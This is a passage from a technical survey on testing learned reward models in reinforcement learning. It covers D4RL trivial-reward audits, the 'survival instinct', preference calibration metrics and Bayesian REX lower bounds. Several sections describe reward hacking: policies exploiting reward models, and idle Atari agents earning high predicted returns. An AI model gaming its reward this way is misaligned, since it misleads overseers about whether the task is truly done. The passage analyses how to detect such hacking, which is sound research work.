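Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure success by whether answers are correct, rather than by ratings from a gold model or another language model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's error is larger on unusual responses, and they subtract a multiple of it from the reward. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter language model on three sets of reasoning problems when it generates 512 responses and returns the one with the highest score.

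| Score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model minus error | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Lowest error only | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

Subtracting the error raised accuracy on all three sets, although Yu and colleagues trained the small network only on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. But ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response gave nearly the same result on GSM8K and better results on the other two. Most of the improvement seems to come from preferring typical responses, including those that follow the required answer format. This preference helps on problems with a correct answer that the model often finds, but may not help with requests where the best response is unusual.

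Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and ByteDance wrote some of the papers in this section, but those papers report experiments and don't describe how the companies train their products. The largest policy with a published size in any of the experiments has 14 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models.

### Conservative training before online training

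Developers may first train a policy conservatively on fixed comparisons and then continue with new responses scored by a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage made the second less safe, contrary to what one would expect. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 policy with DPO at ρ = 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher ρ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. They then trained each version online against the mean of three smaller reward models and measured true performance by accuracy on GSM8K.

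Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of accuracy, relative to its own starting value. It came to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, so the most conservative policy did worst. Several weaknesses make this poor evidence that conservatism was the cause:

- **Sample size.** There are only three conditions and no error bars. Three unrelated numbers would fall in increasing order one time in six.
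- **Confounding.** The value of ρ also set the strength of the KL penalty during online training, so the conditions differed in both stages.
- **The measure.** At ρ = 0.31 the gap between relative reward and relative accuracy fell to about −3 million, probably because the starting accuracy was zero and the formula divided by a tiny number. A negative gap means that accuracy was ahead, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the reward overestimating performance.
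- **The mechanism.** They argue that a high ρ makes responses less varied and that this leaves the policy more open to exploiting the reward model. The measured variety was almost the same in all three conditions, and their proof implies that a higher ρ makes responses more varied.

A convincing test would vary ρ only in the first stage, keep the online penalty fixed and repeat each run several times. The experiment does illustrate a more basic limit of conservative training: staying close to the reference model in the first stage can't make up for comparisons the reward models need in the second. They learned from comparisons of general chatbot responses, but the online stage used mathematics problems, so they needed comparisons of mathematical answers.

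## Checking whether the learned reward and its uncertainty can be trusted

A policy can score well on a task even if its reward model has learned nothing, because some offline algorithms do well on some datasets without any reward information. Many studies of learned rewards never test for this. The test is to set every reward in the recordings to zero or another constant, train again with the same algorithm and compare the scores.

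### The audit of D4RL

Shin and colleagues ran this test with AWR on 17 D4RL datasets. For each one they compared the score from the true rewards with three trivial scores: from a constant reward (the dataset's average), from a zero reward and from a policy that acts at random. They summarised the comparison as a degradation percentage:

max(true score − best trivial score, 0) / (true score − worst trivial score) × 100%

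For Maze2D-Medium, this is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5) = 89.8 / 104.1, or 86.3%. The best trivial score, 44.8, came from the random policy, so AWR without a useful reward did worse than random movement in this maze.

| Dataset | Degradation | True reward | Random policy | Zero | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87.3% | 104.4 | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
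| Flow-Merge | 57.7% | 160.3 | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 20.0% | 11.0 | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 2.5% | 4,096.0 | −285.8 | 3,898.3 | 3,984.4 |
| Hopper, random | 0% | 123.3 | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 0% | 1,152.1 | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 |

On Hopper-Medium, training with the constant reward produced a higher score than training with the true reward, so a good score there is weak evidence that a learned reward is accurate. Only five of the 17 datasets reached the 20% threshold that Shin and colleagues set for their main experiments, and two of those are doubtful. HalfCheetah-random reaches it only because 19.98% was rounded up, and the kitchen robot's 25% is calculated from raw scores that all round to 0.2 or 0.3.

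The result also depends on the algorithm. On HalfCheetah-medium-replay, degradation is 4.6% with AWR but 73% with CQL by the same formula (the true reward scored 5,602.9 and the constant reward 1,145.4). In the medium maze, BEAR, another offline algorithm, scored only 18.6 with the true reward, less than the random policy, so its degradation there is zero. A study should therefore run the test with the algorithm it uses for its main results. For algorithms other than AWR, Shin and colleagues instead divided by the size of the true reward's score, which gives very large percentages when that score is near zero. One result of 392% would be 31% under the first formula.

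### How a policy can do well without a reward

If every reward is zero, every return and advantage is zero too. AWR then gives each recorded action a weight of exp(0) = 1, which makes it plain imitation. Imitation is enough when the recordings are already good, as in HalfCheetah-medium, where it scored 95% as much as training on the true reward.

A constant reward can do better than imitation if some episodes end early. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, and one continues for 100 steps and the other for 300. With a reward of 0.01 per step and no discounting, their returns are 1 and 3. At T = 1, AWR gives the longer recording's action e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of the shorter one's. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so favoring longer recordings teaches the robot to stay upright. On Hopper's random recordings, imitation scored 29.1 and the constant reward 129.8,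 slightly more than the true reward. In HalfCheetah, where all episodes last 1,000 steps, the constant and zero rewards gave similar scores.

A learned reward can benefit in the same way by accident, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine the constant added to every step's reward. If training happens to leave the rewards mostly positive, a Hopper policy may stay upright for reasons unrelated to the person's answers. A fair control is therefore a constant reward equal to the learned reward's average over the recordings.

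### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested worse rewards than these in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms on D4RL and Meta-World, using one of four rewards for each agent: the true reward, zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets, the negative reward produced policies that did better than imitation learning, and a few did better than the policy trained on the true reward.

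Li and colleagues' explanation combines pessimism with a helpful bias in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives a low value to any future that the recordings don't cover. It therefore approximately maximises the return under the reward labels in the data, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions for the whole episode. They call this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. The bias is helpful if most ways of staying within the data are also good by the true reward, because the policy will then be good whatever the labels are.

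Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so the lowest possible value is −100. Under a reversed reward, a hopping robot might receive −0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of −50 if it never falls. The recordings stop after a fall, and a fully pessimistic algorithm values what follows at −100, so the robot stays upright even though its reward penalises every hop. If the program instead recorded a fall as a final state worth 0, falling would be the better choice. Li and colleagues removed those final transitions from the Hopper and Walker data when they trained on wrong rewards.

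The effect was much weaker on two kinds of data. Some Hopper and Walker datasets mix recordings from many policies, so a policy can stay close to the data and still perform well or badly. On these, training with wrong rewards generally gave worse results than training with the true one. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, and policies trained there with wrong rewards at best matched imitation in most cases. The results also depended on the algorithm. With wrong rewards, CQL failed almost completely on the Walker datasets, while IQL performed better.

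To measure the bias in a dataset, Li and colleagues propose

best return / max(best return − lowest return from a wrong reward, 0)

where the wrong rewards are the zero, random and reversed ones. If the best possible return is 100 and the worst of the three policies earns 80, the bias is 5. If it earns 20, the bias is 1.25. Shin and colleagues compare the true reward with the best trivial score instead, which is the stricter test of whether a benchmark needs a reward at all. Li and colleagues' measure is better for judging how much harm a bad reward could do.

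Li and colleagues describe offline learning as "doubly robust" because it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data have a helpful bias. This helps when the goal is a safe policy, but it makes claims about reward uncertainty harder to test. Suppose a policy trained to maximise CVaR keeps a robot out of a dangerous area. If no recording enters that area, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would probably keep the robot out even with reversed rewards, so the result would not be evidence for CVaR.

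In *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), a method that learns from patients' preferences performed significantly worse only when all the reward labels were reversed. The paper presents this as evidence of safety and suggests pessimism as the cause. But a policy that depended mainly on the labels should start to perform badly once more than half of them are reversed. The good behaviour probably came more from the recorded data than from the patients' preferences.

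The bias can also keep the policy from learning what the person wants, because staying close to old behaviour doesn't produce new behaviour such as OPRL's maze orbits. Varied recordings make new behaviour possible, but they also weaken the survival instinct. A wrong reward is therefore most dangerous when the recordings are varied, which is also when OPRL is most useful.

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) responds to this problem by training on all three wrong rewards to check that a dataset is suitable before using it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) avoids the problem by testing mainly on a different set of simulated tasks, with recordings collected by exploration.

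### Testing the predicted preferences

The reward distribution can be tested without training a policy. The program holds back some of the person's answers, predicts them by averaging the probabilities from all the sampled reward functions, and compares the predictions with the answers. The held-back pairs should be a random sample, because pairs chosen for high disagreement are harder than usual. They should also come from different recordings than the training pairs, or overlapping segments will make the predictions look more accurate than they are.

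Accuracy is the share of answers predicted correctly, regardless of confidence. Log loss is the Bradley-Terry penalty averaged over the held-back answers, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the answer, counted as 1 or 0. Calibration error is the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged across groups of predictions with similar confidence. The table compares two models that each predict 80% of answers correctly, one always with 80% confidence and the other always with 99%.

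| Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 99% | 80% | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The overconfident model has a higher log loss than predicting 50% every time, which would give 0.69. Overconfidence usually occurs because the reward scale has grown too large during training. Multiplying all the rewards by a single number, fitted on separate answers, corrects much of it without changing which segment the model prefers.

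These tests need more answers than OPRL uses for training. In its pilot study, 85 of each person's 100 answers would be left for testing. An accuracy of 78% on 85 answers has a margin of error of about 9 points. Dividing those answers into ten confidence groups would leave only eight or nine in each, so log loss is more useful than calibration error for a test set this small. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration error and Brier score for five methods. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error, and an ensemble with actively chosen questions had the lowest Brier score, but the comparison covers only one task and three runs.

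Good calibration doesn't show that disagreement between reward functions is informative. A prediction of 60% may mean that the person is nearly indifferent or that the reward functions disagree, and calibration doesn't show which. Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement is informative in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, the source of the weak correlation mentioned earlier. They trained one model on the full set of human comparisons and used its predicted probabilities to generate artificial answers, so they knew each answer's exact probability. They then trained an ensemble on some of these answers and measured the KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities for each test pair. The rank correlation between this error and the members' disagreement was at most 0.36, although the predicted preferences had been well calibrated in an earlier test on human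 answers. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

A version of this test for offline control could use data unlike the training set. In the maze example where every comparison came from the left-hand side, the program would ask the person about pairs from the right-hand side and sort them by how much the members' predicted probabilities differ. If the log loss is high mainly where the members disagree, a cautious objective can use their disagreement to identify where the learned reward is unreliable. If the members agree and are wrong, as they were in that example, every objective based on their spread will fail.

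### Accurate rankings and poor policies

Higher accuracy on held-back pairs doesn't guarantee a better policy. On Flow-Merge, the five ways of choosing questions that Shin and colleagues tested gave these accuracies after ten rounds:

| | Random | Ensemble, information gain | Ensemble, disagreement | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 86.1% | 88.1% | 88.4% | 89.3% |

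The policy scores given earlier were in the opposite order, with random questions first and dropout with information gain last. In the medium maze, the most accurate reward model (82.4%) led to a slightly worse policy than the least accurate one (68.6%).

The reversal on Flow-Merge may be partly chance. In raw units, the five policies scored between about 153 and 165, while a policy trained on a constant reward scored 85. All five reward models therefore passed the trivial-reward test easily, and the differences between them are small compared with their lead over the constant reward. Accuracy and performance can also differ because accuracy counts all held-back pairs equally, while a policy depends mostly on the rewards in the places it might go. A reward function can rank 95% of recorded pairs correctly and still be wrong about a shortcut that the policy ends up taking.

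Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026) found similar evidence on a real robot. In *The Right Kind of Wrong*, they trained a robot arm on three tasks with five versions of a reward model, giving 15 pairs of reward and task. They also scored each reward model on recordings of other policies that people had marked for partial success. The robot's success rate had a correlation of 0.40 with the reward model's ability to rank these recordings and 0.24 with its ability to detect success. With only 15 pairs, the 0.40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from slightly negative to strongly positive. Each success rate comes from just 20 trials.

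The offline scores did identify the one reward that was clearly broken. In a cup-stacking task, the original reward model output about 50% progress before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training on this reward cut the success rate from 45% to 5%. The robot practised during training, so these figures don't transfer directly to offline learning. Still, it is reasonable to use tests on held-back data to reject bad rewards and not to choose between good ones.

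### Lower bounds on a policy's return

Bayesian REX can evaluate a finished policy under the whole posterior. Its rewards are linear in the features, so the policy's return under a sampled weight vector w is w · Φ, where Φ is the policy's expected total of each feature. Brown and colleagues estimated Φ from 100 rollouts of each policy, calculated the return under every sample and sorted the results. The 5th percentile is a lower bound that the true return exceeds with 95% posterior probability. With the sampling settings described earlier, the bound is roughly the 488th lowest of 9,750 returns.

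They applied this to agents partly trained on the true game score and to a policy that does nothing. In some Atari games, doing nothing lets the game run for a very long time, so the policy earns a high return if the learned reward is slightly positive at each step.

| Game | Policy | Mean predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
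| Beam Rider | Doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Trained on the MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Breakout | Doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Seaquest | Best partly trained agent | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Doing nothing | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing ranks first by mean return but last by the bound, by a wide margin. The game lasted 99,994 steps, so the mean return is about 0.001 per step and the bound is about −0.016. The sampled rewards for one idle step differ only slightly, but the differences add up over the game. This is the strongest example of using the posterior's spread to detect reward hacking that the average reward would have encouraged.

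The bound was less reliable in the other two games. In Breakout, the best player had the lowest bound, probably because it reached parts of the game that no ranked recording had shown. A low bound can therefore mean that a policy is unfamiliar rather than bad. In Seaquest, the bound failed completely, since it was far higher for doing nothing than for any trained agent.

A little more human judgement corrected the error in both games. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added one ranked recording of each suspect policy, which raised the good player's bound to 289.1 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5. In Seaquest, adding one ranked recording of the idle policy lowered its bound to −578.2. But the idle policy's original bound in Seaquest did not look suspicious, so someone had to suspect the policy for another reason.

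Episode length also distorted the bounds in a test with human players of Space Invaders. A player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing got a bound of 39.0, while one who shot some of the aliens and scored 315 got 25.9. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each game, the player who hid got 13.8 and the one who shot aliens got 15.0. This check needs only recordings, so researchers could run it in any study with episodes of different lengths.

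Brown and colleagues note that the bounds depend on good features, accurate preferences and a random walk that explores the posterior quickly. The last is the easiest to check, by running several walks from different starting points and comparing their bounds. The bounds also don't account for the error in estimating Φ from 100 rollouts. If a program trains a policy to raise its bound, the bound is no longer an independent check, because training will favour policies whose bounds happen to be too high.

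Replacing the posterior with an ensemble or dropout gave mixed results. Dropout rated doing nothing above every trained agent in Breakout and Seaquest. An ensemble of five networks predicted the lowest mean return for doing nothing in all five games. However, in Breakout it also predicted a much lower return for a player who scored 401 than for one who scored 2, so it may have been penalising long games rather than idleness.

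### What can be done offline

The tests of predicted preferences need more answers from people but no rollouts. The trivial-reward test is only partly offline. Its control policies can be trained without new data, but scoring them requires running them and knowing the true reward. Li and colleagues' measure of bias and the gold-reward tests of language models also require both.

An offline learner can still train one policy on the learned reward and another on a constant reward, then compare the actions they choose in the recorded states. If the actions are almost the same, the person's answers have had little effect on the policy. If the actions differ, the comparison doesn't show which policy is better.

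Bayesian REX's bounds need no rollouts for recorded behaviour, because the program can add up the features directly. For a new policy, the program has to estimate Φ from other policies' recordings, and as with an offline PG-BROIL, you can't detect a bad estimate from the spread. Where it is safe, a short supervised trial on the real system, with a person comparing the new behaviour against old recordings, is then a more reliable check.

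| Symptom | Likely cause | Deciding test | Rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reward gives a good policy | Good recordings, or episode length that reveals the goal | Retrain with zero, constant and reversed rewards | Yes, for scores |
| A cautious objective makes no difference to safety | The recordings contain no unsafe behaviour | Repeat with recordings that include some | Yes |
| Accuracy is good but log loss is above 0.69 | Reward scale too large | Check calibration on held-back answers | No |
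| Reward models agree but new answers contradict them | Shared error | Ask about a region the comparisons missed | No |
| Predicted return rises with episode length | Arbitrary constant in the reward | Compare segments of equal length | No |
| Accuracy is good but the policy is poor | Reward wrong where the policy goes, or a weak algorithm | Train the same algorithm on the true reward, if known | Yes |
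| High mean return but a very low bound | Reward hacking, or good but unfamiliar behaviour | Have a person rank a recording of the policy | Yes |
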